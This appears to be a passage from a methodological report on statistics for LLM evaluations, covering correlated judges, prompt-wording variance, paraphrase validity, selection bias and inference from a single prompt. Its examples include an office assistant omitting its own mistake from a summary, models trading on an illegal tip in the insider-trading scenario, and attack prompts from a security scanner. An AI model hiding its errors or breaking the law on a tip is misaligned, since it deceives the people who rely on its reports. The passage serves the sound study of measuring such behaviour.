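Averaging over judges reduces errors that differ from judge to judge. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average over $J$ judges has error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right).$$

Only the second term shrinks as $J$ grows. The panel is worth as much as $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21, which made ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Choosing judges from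 different model families or with different prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors.

A bias common to all judges is worse, because adding judges doesn't average it out. If every judge counts a refusal that mentions locksmiths' tools as harmful, a larger panel only narrows the interval around the same wrong rate. Averaging over Zhang's 12 judge prompts has a similar limit. It gives DeepSeek a rate of 26%, but if the strictest reading of the definition is right, the true rate is closer to 13%.

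### Human labels

Human labels show how often a judge is wrong and in which direction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on short answers built so that the correct verdicts were known. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. A standard reliability coefficient did not reveal this leniency, because it was nearly the same for the judge's verdicts (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523).

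People also disagree about difficult cases, so evaluators need several annotators and a written standard. In Messing's study of how favourably responses described state institutions, nine people agreed only moderately. Single judge configurations matched their majority view 76% of the time on average, and averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80%. Accuracy was 100% on the third of items where the configurations varied least and 55% on the third where they varied most. Evaluators can therefore use disagreement between judges to choose which items people review, but people should also check some unanimous labels, given the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong.

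With enough human labels, an evaluator can correct a rate for the judge's errors. If the judge detects a share $s$ of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, the observed rate $q$ and the true rate $p$ satisfy

$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Both of the judge's error rates can depend on the wording. Suppose a model produces harmful responses 1% of the time under two wordings, and the judge detects 90% of them. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses to the first wording and 5% to the second, the observed rates will be about 3% and 6%. The model will seem twice as dangerous under the second wording, and rerunning the prompts will make this false difference look more certain. The evaluator therefore needs human labels for responses to every wording, or at least every kind of wording.

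When misbehaviour is rare, a small sample of human labels is not enough to estimate the judge's false-alarm rate $f$ precisely. If people find 4 false alarms among 200 safe responses, the 95% interval for $f$ runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so an observed rate of 3% could consist entirely of false alarms. People can label more efficiently by reading every flagged response, which at 3% means 30 in 1,000, and then a random sample of the others to estimate how many harmful responses the judge missed.

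## Whether the tested wordings are a fair sample

Even with perfect labels and unlimited runs, an evaluator would know the true rate of bad outcomes only for the tested wordings. Applying those results to other wordings requires an assumption about how the tested ones relate to the rest, and more runs or better judges won't correct that assumption if it is wrong.

### Exchangeability

The assumption is exchangeability, the judgement that nothing known beforehand makes one wording's rate likely to be higher than another's. Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ be the true log-odds of a bad outcome under $k$ wordings. By the definition that Higgins and colleagues use, these are exchangeable if the analyst's joint distribution for them stays the same under every reordering $\pi$ of the labels:

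$$p(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k) = p(\theta_{\pi(1)},\dots,\theta_{\pi(k)}).$$

Five polite requests and one request that threatens to shut the assistant down would not be exchangeable, because most evaluators would expect the threat to produce a different result. If the evaluator includes such a feature as a moderator, the remaining differences may still be exchangeable, which Higgins and colleagues call partial exchangeability.

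Under broad conditions, exchangeable effects behave like independent draws from one distribution, even if nobody drew them at random. Higgins and colleagues count this as an advantage of the Bayesian approach, which requires only a judgement that the effects are similar, not actual random sampling. To predict the effect of an untested wording, though, an evaluator has to extend that judgement to the new wording. An evaluator may have no idea which of six paraphrases of the invoice request will do worst, yet expect a hurried message typed on a phone to do worse than all of them. The prediction interval then applies to further paraphrases by the same evaluator, but not to the hurried message.

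### Four sources of wordings

For claims about ordinary use, the natural population to sample is what users write. Williams and colleagues drew their test prompts uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, but excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Changes in what users wrote between releases contributed less to forecast error than differences between the simulated and real environments. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect copy of the real environment would have reduced their largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. Researchers without access to private data can use WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, which gave weaker but still informative forecasts.

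A sample of user prompts can be used to estimate an overall rate but not τ for a single request, because each user asks for something different. To estimate τ, the evaluator could ask many people to write the same request in their own words, much as participants did in the study of chatbots' responses to signals of suicide risk.

Paraphrases written by a language model are far cheaper, but they cover a narrower range. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked two models to paraphrase benchmark questions without specifying a style. An imperfect automatic classifier labelled most of the results as formal rewrites or synonym swaps, and few as changes of preposition. The missing kinds can affect accuracy. When paraphrases switched between active and passive voice, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on disability-bias questions fell by 7.3% in relative terms, compared with 3.5% for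 the unguided paraphrases.

Evaluators can widen the range of wordings by asking for particular styles. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote prompts in the voices of varied personas, and some of these styles lowered performance by up to 35% compared with Standard American English. *perturber* (2026) describes a software service with separate rewrites for vocabulary, grammar, typos, wordiness, and translation into another language and back. An evaluator who uses these rewrites defines the population of wordings by choosing the mix, and a mix with more typos can have a different mean and τ.

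Messing treats the tested prompts as a sample of those evaluators might have chosen, which suits the question of whether another laboratory would get the same score. For AI agents, Messing also counts the harness (the system prompt, tools and control loop around the model) as part of the prompt. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models with neighbouring scores. Once the intervals accounted for the choice of harness, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

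An attacker's wordings do not fit the random-effects model, which assumes that wordings are exchangeable. An attacker who learns from each refusal will usually write a better fiftieth attempt than first, so the order matters. A prediction interval computed from ordinary paraphrases therefore cannot be used as an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve.

### Checking that variants ask for the same thing

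A prompt variant should keep the item's meaning and answer format, and should still measure the property the test is supposed to measure (the construct). Otherwise, the analysis will count a difference between questions as a difference between wordings.

Suppose the evaluator adds a seventh paraphrase to the invoice scenario: "List the tasks you completed successfully today." The assistant leaves out its mistake in 85 of 100 runs, which is a reasonable response to that request. The same random-effects formulas now give these results:

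| | Six paraphrases | With the faulty seventh |
|---|---|---|
| τ | 0.86 | 1.59 |
| Median rate | 10.8% | 16.6% |
| Prediction interval | 0.9% to 63% | 0.2% to 94% |

One bad paraphrase has nearly doubled τ, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the assistant's honesty depends heavily on phrasing.

Automatic filters catch some of these errors. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated paraphrases of four benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini and discarded those that shared too many words with the original. The same model then checked whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a second program checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. People agreed with the result on 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the benchmark.

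On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, agreement was 92.4%, so up to 7.6% of the paraphrases may have changed the problem. The 13 models' average accuracy was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on the paraphrases than on the original wordings, and faulty paraphrases could account for all of that drop.

Faghih and colleagues then kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems for which the original wording gave a different result from most paraphrases.

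| Model | One checking model | Two checking models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.3% | 22.5% |

The stricter filter removed a third to a half of the apparent sensitivity of the two stronger models, but hardly any for the weaker ones. The exact proportion is uncertain because the change for GPT-4.1 amounts to only about ten problems. The pattern still makes sense, because faulty paraphrases add a similar amount of false variation to every model's results, and this is a larger share of the total when real variation is small. Checking that paraphrases preserve meaning therefore matters most for the least sensitive models. However, an overly strict filter may reject unusual phrasings that real users would write.

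Asking directly whether two wordings set the same task is more useful than measuring their general similarity. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.93 between their judge prompts on an automatic scale, but they also had three people decide whether each pair required the same evaluation task. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) includes a paraphrase with a problem that a similarity score could miss. The question was which two terms describe weather, and the paraphrase changed the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The content is the same, but the new option no longer consists of two terms.

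People disagree about paraphrases too. Chataigner and colleagues had annotators check whether 4,452 paraphrases kept the original meaning, sounded natural and followed the paraphrasing instruction. The annotators agreed only slightly on synonym swaps (kappa of about 0.2). For changes of voice, only about a third of GPT-4o's paraphrases and 39% of DeepSeek's passed. Most failures were paraphrases that didn't follow the instruction, so many of the rejected ones may have kept their meaning.

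A meaning check may pass a variant with the wrong answer format, such as the MMLU prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter. It also can't detect a fault that every variant shares. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a test of whether a model encourages drunk driving. In an early version, the prompts asked for permission to drive after drinking, and a model that reassured users about anything got a high score. Paraphrasing those prompts might have produced a small τ and a precise estimate of the wrong property. In the revised test, 48 of the 80 prompts ask about things like enjoying a commute or planning a night out, and on those a model shows the behaviour only if it brings up drinking and driving unprompted.

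Annotators should make these judgements before anyone sees the results. For *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators judged 328 pairs covering 29 types of paraphrase before the researchers tested any agent, and a majority accepted 324 of them.

### Ten near-copies are not ten studies

Suppose an evaluator writes one request and makes ten variants by swapping synonyms. The variants share the tone, length and structure of the original, so if it is unusually likely to cause trouble, most of them will be too. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the true log-odds of any two variants, relative to the whole population of wordings. The formula for correlated judges also applies here:

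$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

If the correlation between variants is 0.8, ten variants provide as much evidence as 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent ones. Adding more variants can't raise this above 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the correlation is 0.2, ten variants provide as much evidence as about 3.6 independent ones.

Near-copies also lead the evaluator to underestimate τ. If the standard deviation across the whole population is 0.86, as estimated for the invoice scenario, and the correlation between variants is 0.8, the ten variants will typically differ from each other with a standard deviation of $0.86\sqrt{1-0.8}$, or 0.38. Ignoring sampling noise, the evaluator will report a standard error of $0.38/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.12, for the average log-odds, when the correct figure is $0.86/\sqrt{1.2}$, or about 0.78. The prediction interval will also be too narrow. The evaluator can't detect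 the problem from the data, because ten rewrites of one original contain no information about how much originals differ.

An evaluator can solve this by starting with several independently written originals, making a few rewrites of each, and giving the originals their own random effect. This separates the variance between originals from the variance among rewrites of the same original. If the budget allows only ten wordings, ten originals are better than ten rewrites of one, and would reduce the standard error in this example to 0.27.

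### Clustering prompts by meaning

Evaluators who use an existing benchmark cannot always tell which prompts share an origin. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, infer the groups from the text. Their method converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then groups nearby prompts into $S$ clusters. If prompt $i$ belongs to cluster $c(i)$ and the model's response has the target property in $x_i$ of $m$ runs, then

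$$x_i \sim \text{Binomial}(m,\ p_{c(i)}), \qquad p_c \sim \text{Beta}(1,1), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{c=1}^{S} p_c.$$

All the prompts in a cluster share one success rate. The overall rate $\bar p$ weights each cluster equally, however many prompts it contains. The number of clusters is unknown, so the analysis averages over many possible values, with more weight on those that fit the results better.

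Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that scans language models for security weaknesses. Each set had 36 to 64 prompts, and they ran every prompt 25 times on two small, older models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. Treating all the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

Clustering also changed a comparison between the models. One set of prompts is designed to make a model print raw control codes that can disrupt other software. The plain average success rate was 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia, but the clustering model estimated 26% and 24%. With hand-labelled groups, the estimates were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. The apparent 10-point gap came largely from a few kinds of attack that appeared many times.

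The method assumes equal rates within a cluster, so it is a poor fit for prompt variants. Six paraphrases of the invoice request would probably form one cluster, which would set τ to zero when the evaluator wants to test whether it is zero. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest allowing rates to vary within clusters as a future extension. Their intervals also cover only the clusters in the benchmark. For Mamba on the control-code attacks, the interval ran from 24% to 28%, compared with 22% to 40% for the conventional method, although the clustering model counted fewer independent samples. An interval for new kinds of attack would have to include the variation between clusters.

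Prompts with similar text do not always produce similar results either. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) found that models' performance was correlated across prompts, but similarity in the prompts' meaning helped explain the correlation on only one benchmark, the news collection CNN/Daily Mail. On another, performance was correlated because models failed different prompts for the same reason, such as being unable to do arithmetic. An evaluator who groups prompts by embedding alone would miss this kind of correlation.

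### Prompts chosen for their results

Prompts can be selected for their results, much as medical journals publish mainly striking trials. A researcher who wants to demonstrate deception may try many scenarios and keep the one that works best, while a developer may prefer the wording that makes its model look safest.

Publishing only selected wordings can change the reported rate a lot, even when nobody falsifies anything. Suppose a researcher and a developer each try 20 independent wordings from the distribution fitted to the invoice scenario, where the median rate is 10.8%. The highest and lowest of 20 draws from a bell curve are each typically about 1.87 standard deviations from the middle. If the researcher publishes only the wording with the highest rate and the developer only the one with the lowest, the true rates for those wordings will typically be about 38% and 2.4%.

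Messing uses the same reasoning to estimate how much a developer could gain on Chatbot Arena by submitting many versions of a model and publishing the best score. He cites a developer that privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4. In his data, picking the best of 27 would add 56 points to a rating based on one judge and one prompt, but only 32 points if the rating averaged over three judges and five prompts. Pooling therefore reduces the gain from selection as well as the random error.

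Publication can also change how later models respond to a prompt, because models may learn the prompt from their training data and developers may train against it directly. The published wording of one well-known prompt made models look unusually unsafe, although most evaluators would expect publication to have the opposite effect.

### The insider-trading prompt

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues published a scenario in which an AI system manages a struggling company's investments and receives an illegal tip about a merger. Aithos, a foundation that studies the reliability of AI decisions, tested 36 wordings of this scenario in *minor wording changes produce major shifts in ai behavior*, running each 300 times on seven models. The two OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade on the tip, but the other four models' behaviour changed greatly with the wording. Llama 3.3 broke the law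 in 43% of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. The rates for the four company names imply a τ of about 1.0, which is larger than the τ for the invoice paraphrases.

Some of the changes were more substantive. In one full rewrite, the tip came from "a contact" instead of "a reliable source", and the stock "should jump significantly" instead of "will skyrocket". A weaker tip is less tempting, so some of the variation between full rewrites may reflect a different dilemma. Changing the company names doesn't raise this objection.

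For all four models, the published wording produced more violations than the average over the variants. In *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, Aithos then tested 200 new variants, 50 in each of four length classes, and ran each variant 100 times. Qwen 3 broke the law in about 31% of runs with the published prompt and at similar rates with variants of similar length, but almost never with much shorter or much longer ones. Llama 3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt and stayed close to zero only with the much shorter variants. An evaluator could therefore have reported almost any rate for Llama 3.3 by choosing the prompt's length.

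The evidence is weak for Aithos's suggestion that newer models had seen the published prompt in training and developed a blind spot around it. Several other models also misbehaved most around the published prompt, including some whose training data ended before its publication. Aithos attributes the older models' results to a local optimum, meaning that the original wording happened to be especially good at provoking the behaviour. That could also explain the newer models' results, and it is the expected result if the original researchers had refined the scenario until it worked. Qwen 3 misbehaved at similar rates on other prompts of the same length, which also suggests that its behaviour did not depend on recognising the exact text.

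Faghih and colleagues similarly point out that, on accuracy benchmarks, models sometimes fail on the published wording of a question and succeed on paraphrases, so ordinary sensitivity to wording can look like the effect of having seen the question in training. To separate the two, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without the prompt in their training data. Whatever the cause, the published insider-trading prompt is not typical of the wordings of its scenario, and an analysis that treats it as typical will overstate the rate.

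### Correcting for selection, or preventing it

Medical reviewers look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, so a gap on one side suggests that some went unpublished. Funnel plots work poorly for prompt variants, partly because evaluators usually run every wording the same number of times, so there are no small studies. The six invoice paraphrases would also produce a lopsided plot even though the evaluator reported all of them. This is because the wordings with the fewest bad outcomes have the largest sampling variances on the log-odds scale.

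Selection models try to correct the bias. The analyst specifies the probability $s(y)$ that a result $y$ gets published, and the published results then follow the density

$$f_{\text{pub}}(y) = \frac{s(y)\,f(y)}{\int s(u)\,f(u)\,du},$$

where $f$ is the distribution before selection. If the analyst knew $s$, the original distribution could be recovered from enough data. In medicine, the usual guess is that statistically significant results are more likely to appear. For prompts there is no comparable convention, and half a dozen published wordings can't distinguish a researcher who tried ten prompts from one who tried a thousand. If the researcher kept a log of the discarded prompts, the evaluator can simply include them. Selection models are best kept for sensitivity analysis when someone pools prompts from several publications.

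It is better to prevent selection by fixing the sampling rule before running any model. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, divided more than 200,000 prompts into 20 groups by language and type of risk, then drew 1% of each group at random, which gave 1,993 prompts. This meant nobody could favour a prompt because of its results. But the harmful prompts all came from one existing test set, and the real user prompts from WildChat included only those labelled safe. The sample therefore represents those two collections, not the harmful requests that users send.

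An evaluator could collect 60 independent phrasings of a request, have annotators reject any that change its meaning, test a random 20 of the rest, and report all 20 results. The random draw justifies treating the phrasings as exchangeable even if they differ in obvious ways, because chance alone decides which ones are tested. It also makes the untested phrasings that passed annotation exchangeable with the tested ones, as a prediction interval requires. The evaluator can publish this procedure while keeping the phrasings private, and draw new ones for the next model.

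## What a single-prompt result can support

Readers of a safety evaluation usually get one rate from one wording of each item. They can still work out how far that rate might be from the rates under other wordings if they have an estimate of τ, the standard deviation between wordings, from another source.

### One wording, 100 runs

Suppose the evaluator of the AI office assistant had tested only wording B, under which the assistant left out its mistake in 5 of 100 runs. The 95% confidence interval for B's own rate is 2.2% to 11.2%. Suppose also that τ, estimated from earlier tests of similar scenarios with many wordings each, is about 0.86 on the log-odds scale.

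Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, work out what one medical study implies about others like it. If the study has standard error $s$ and the analyst has no prior information about the overall mean $\mu$, then for a given τ

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mu) = s^2 + \tau^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\theta_{\text{new}}) = s^2 + 2\tau^2.$$

The variance for the mean includes $\tau^2$ once because the tested wording may be unusually good or bad. The variance for a new wording includes it twice because the new wording may be unusual too. Wording B has a log-odds of −2.94 and a sampling variance of 0.21. The standard error is therefore 0.97 for the median wording and 1.30 for a new one, which gives these 95% intervals:

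| Quantity | 5 bad outcomes in 100 runs | Unlimited runs at a rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Rate under wording B | 2.2% to 11.2% | 5% |
| Rate under the median wording | 0.8% to 26% | 1.0% to 22% |
| Rate under one new wording | 0.4% to 40% | 0.5% to 36% |

Even with unlimited runs of B, the odds of a bad outcome under the median wording could be 5.4 times higher or lower than under B, because $e^{1.96 \times 0.86}$ is 5.4. Under a new wording, the odds could differ from those under B by a factor of about 11.

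Röver and Friede also show that the formula for a new study is equivalent to discounting the old data. Each old observation counts as only a fraction of a new one:

$$a_0 = \frac{1}{1 + 2\tau^2/s^2}.$$

The fraction is about one-eighth for wording B, so the 100 runs of B are worth roughly 12 runs of whichever wording a user types next. An unlimited number of runs of B would be worth only about 14.

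### When borrowing τ is justified

A single wording contains no information about τ. Röver and Friede show that when an analyst has no prior information about the mean, seeing one study does not change their distribution for τ. The extra width in the table therefore comes entirely from the borrowed value and is only as reliable as that value.

The best source for estimating τ is a large collection of similar tests. *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity* (Turner, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) draws on 14,886 medical meta-analyses. According to *Two new methods to fit models for network meta-analysis*, its distributions cover 80 settings, combining 16 types of outcome with five types of comparison, so a reviewer can pick the distribution that matches the trials at hand. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) takes the same approach in genetics, using many other variants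 to estimate how much a variant's effect differs between studies, because each variant alone has too few studies. A laboratory could estimate τ for prompts from hundreds of items with a few wordings each.

Evaluators should not borrow the medical values themselves. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) describes a τ of 0.5 as substantial and 1 as large, which would put 0.86 near the large end. But that scale is for odds ratios, which compare two groups within the same trial. Anything that raises the risk in both groups equally cancels out of an odds ratio but would change a single rate.

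Borrowing τ from earlier tests is reasonable when they measured the same kind of behaviour on the same scale, in similar models, with the same sort of rewording. A τ estimated from synonym swaps is too small for a claim about everything users might write. The earlier tests also need to include enough wordings in total. With only the six invoice paraphrases, τ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.7. In the single-prompt case, the interval for the median wording would be 1.4% to 17% if τ were 0.5, and 0.02% to 92% if it were 2.7.

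Without suitable data, an evaluator can start by judging how much results are likely to differ between wordings. *Dynamically borrowing strength from another study through shrinkage estimation* (2018) suggests choosing the largest factor by which two studies would plausibly differ and converting it to a value of τ. If the odds under two wordings would rarely differ by more than a factor of ten, τ is about $\ln(10)/(1.96\sqrt{2})$, or 0.83.

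A fixed τ also hides the uncertainty in that judgement, so a distribution is better. One of Röver and Friede's examples is a study of a childhood kidney disease whose standard error, 0.451, is almost the same as wording B's 0.459, so their results carry over to wording B. They tried half-normal priors on τ with scales of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Applied to wording B, these priors give intervals of about 2–14%, 0.9–23% and 0.2–56% for a new wording. An evaluator who can't defend one of these priors over the others should publish all three intervals.

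In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) say a conservative reading would roughly double the usual standard error, but they think it "hasty to recommend a specific multiplier" for general use. They calculated multipliers for 86 meta-analyses in psychology and economics. The median was 1.08 when laboratories repeated the same experiment on different groups of people, and 3.36 when researchers tested the same hypothesis with different experimental designs, although the estimates for different designs came from only two papers.

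A standard multiplier would work even less well for prompts, because the correct multiplier depends on the number of runs. For wording B, allowing for τ multiplies the standard error by 2.1 after 100 runs and by 19 after 10,000 runs with the same observed rate. Evaluators should borrow τ instead, since it does not depend on the number of runs.

### Existence, rates, thresholds and absence

Wording B's five bad outcomes show that the assistant can hide a mistake, whatever τ is, if at least one of the five labels is right. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of honest summaries, it will flag five or more in 100 about 5% of the time even if the assistant never hides anything. Someone should therefore read the five responses.

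A claim about the rate has to specify which wordings it covers. The ordinary interval is enough for the claim that "the assistant hid its mistake in 5% of runs of this prompt." But "the assistant hides its mistakes about 5% of the time" is a claim about wordings in general, and the data are consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.8% to 26% under the median wording.

Release decisions often rely on thresholds. Suppose a developer requires a rate below 10%. Given the 100 runs, the probability of meeting that requirement is about 95% for B, 78% for the median wording, and 72% for a new wording. Unlimited runs at a rate of 5% would raise the last two probabilities to only 81% and 73%.

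A single wording can still pass if its rate is far enough below the threshold. If τ is 0.86 and the evaluator has run the wording enough times to know its rate, that rate must be 2.6% or lower to give 95% confidence that the median wording's rate is below 10%, and 1.5% or lower to give the same confidence about a new wording. A developer could write such a margin into the rule in advance.

A claim that a behaviour is absent needs the most evidence, and repeated runs of one wording provide little of it. After 3,000 runs without a bad outcome, an evaluator can be 95% confident that this wording's rate is below 0.1%. If wordings follow a bell curve with a τ of 0.86, a new wording might have a rate of around 1%. But suppose that one wording in 20 reliably triggers the behaviour and the others never do. A randomly chosen wording then has a 95% chance of never showing the behaviour, however many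 times the evaluator runs it. The evaluator needs 59 independent wordings to have a 95% chance of including at least one trigger, and a few runs of each would be enough.

### Comparing two models

Evaluators often want to know which of two models is safer, and a single wording supports this kind of claim better than a claim about either model's rate. If a wording makes bad outcomes more likely in both models by the same factor in the odds, it doesn't affect the comparison. Let $b_i$ be the effect of wording $i$ that models A and B share, and let $d_{iA}$ and $d_{iB}$ be the effects specific to each model. The difference in their log-odds is

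$$y_{iA} - y_{iB} = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (d_{iA} - d_{iB}) + \text{noise}.$$

The shared effect $b_i$ has cancelled. The difference between $d_{iA}$ and $d_{iB}$, the model-by-prompt interaction, remains. If both models have the same τ and their wording effects have correlation $\rho$, then with $V$ shared wordings and unlimited runs the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac{2\tau^2(1-\rho)}{V}.$$

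Suppose the evaluator tests both models with the same wording and τ is 0.86. If ρ is 0.8, the observed odds ratio could differ from the typical one by a factor of 2.9 in either direction. The factor is 5.4 if ρ is 0.5, and about 11 if the models' reactions are unrelated, which is no better than testing each model with a different wording. If the wordings that help one model tend to hurt the other, sharing a wording is worse than using different ones. Evaluators can't assume ρ is high, because some pairs of paraphrases produced nearly opposite rankings in Mizrahi and colleagues' accuracy tests.

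With several wordings, the evaluator can measure the interaction. Suppose two assistants each get 1,000 runs of the six invoice wordings.

| Wording | Model A | Model B | Odds ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 2.0 |
| B | 5% | 4% | 1.3 |
| C | 8% | 3% | 2.8 |
| D | 12% | 9% | 1.4 |
| E | 20% | 9% | 2.5 |
| F | 31% | 20% | 1.8 |

Model A's odds of a bad outcome are 1.9 times model B's on average, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 2.6. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to 0.45 to 7.9, which is too wide to show which model is safer. The odds ratios also vary more than run-to-run noise would explain, so the size of model A's disadvantage depends on the wording. An evaluator with only wording B would have correctly concluded that model A was worse but underestimated the difference.

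The limit Anand found for comparisons under a single judge has a similar cause. If the judge is lenient towards one model's style of refusal, testing both models on more of the same items doesn't remove that advantage.

### GSM-Symbolic

The conclusions of some well-known studies change when the analysis allows for these layers of variation. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used a t-test to check whether models did worse on the rewritten mathematics questions, but the test treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact.

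Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the original questions and averaged 82.1% on the 50 new sets, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points across sets. In the t-test, the drop is about 12 standard errors. But the score on the original questions is uncertain too, as Ivanova and colleagues argue in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). If the 100 questions are a sample, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 3.2 points, which alone reduces the drop to 1.8 standard errors.

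A test that treats the two sets of questions as unrelated errs in the opposite direction, because it ignores that each new question has an original to compare it with. Długosz and colleagues used a statistical model that keeps this pairing. When they re-ran Phi-3.5-mini, its accuracy fell from 87% to 79.4%. That drop was significant on its own (p = 0.013) but not after correction for testing 20 models (p = 0.25). Eight models had significant changes before the correction, but only phi-2's drop, from 60% to 39.7%, remained significant after it.

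These results undermine the claims about individual models more than the claim of a general decline. In Długosz and colleagues' data, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the new versions, with an average drop of 5.3 points. This is weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be, because every model answered the same 100 originals and many belong to the same families. The larger numbers in the new versions also explain some of the drop. But the 12 models whose individual tests were not significant may still have been affected.

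Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but reply that a model that truly understood a question would give the same answer when only the names changed, and that real models don't. This claim about consistency on individual questions can be true even if average accuracy stays the same, so it doesn't depend on the disputed t-test. However, it is weaker than the claim that rewording makes models worse.

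The largest drops in the original study came from adding an irrelevant clause to each question, which cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test on GPT-4o and two newer Claude models, with new clauses because the original ones were not public. Before any filtering, the new clauses caused a similar drop. An AI auditor judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be irrelevant, and on those questions accuracy fell by 0–2 points, indistinguishable from zero. A second auditor disagreed about many of the clauses, but the questions with clauses it accepted also showed no detectable drop. Most of the apparent failure therefore came from clauses that a careful reader might have used in the calculation.

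### Chatbot Arena and Terminal-Bench

Messing used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena to test whether ordinary confidence intervals are wide enough. Three AI judges scored each match under five wordings of the judging instructions, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording as the right answer. Intervals from a single combination were reasonably accurate with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches, nominal 95% intervals contained the right answer only 78% of the time.

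If the errors follow a bell curve, coverage of 78% means the real standard error was about 1.6 times the reported one. By the same calculation, coverage would fall to about 50% with 10,000 matches. Coverage of Messing's corrected intervals stayed at or above 95%, though the intervals were wider than necessary for this target because they also allowed for new judges and prompts. The experiment varied the judge and its instructions, not the prompts to the tested models, so it shows how a fixed choice distorts intervals but doesn't measure τ for safety prompts.

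Messing also projected how more votes per model would change the gain from publishing only the best of 27 model versions. The gain would fall from 45 rating points to 10 under human voting, but only from 56 to 41 with one AI judge and one judging prompt.

Messing's re-analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 covered 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses and found that none of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models were clearly separated. The published intervals had separated four of the pairs, but those intervals accounted only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks.

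The model-by-harness interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If those effects are independent, the gap between two models under one harness could differ from their average gap over many harnesses by almost 10 points. The result doesn't mean that the whole leaderboard is noise, because neighbouring models are the hardest pairs to separate. Intervals can also overlap when the difference between two models is statistically significant.

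Other work on agents suggests similar caution about small gaps in scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), scores from single runs of the same agent on a set of coding tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model, harness and tasks but different computing resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict resource limits to 0.5% with no limits.

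*Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, but fixing them barely changed the ranking of 19 agents. Switching the harness lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and allowing more time for each task closed the gap. Some of the harness effect therefore comes from time limits, which an evaluator can standardise. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench has since removed eight tasks and fixed 19, so these figures describe an older version.

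### Dividing a fixed budget

An evaluator who is still planning a test can choose how to divide the runs. A design study calculates how precise the result would be with other numbers of items, wordings, judges and repeats. With $I$ items, $V$ wordings, $J$ judges and $R$ runs of each item in each wording, a simplified version of Messing's formula is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{I} + \frac{\tau^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_{IV}^2}{IV} + \frac{\sigma_{IJ}^2}{IJ} + \frac{\sigma_{VJ}^2}{VJ} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{IVR}.$$

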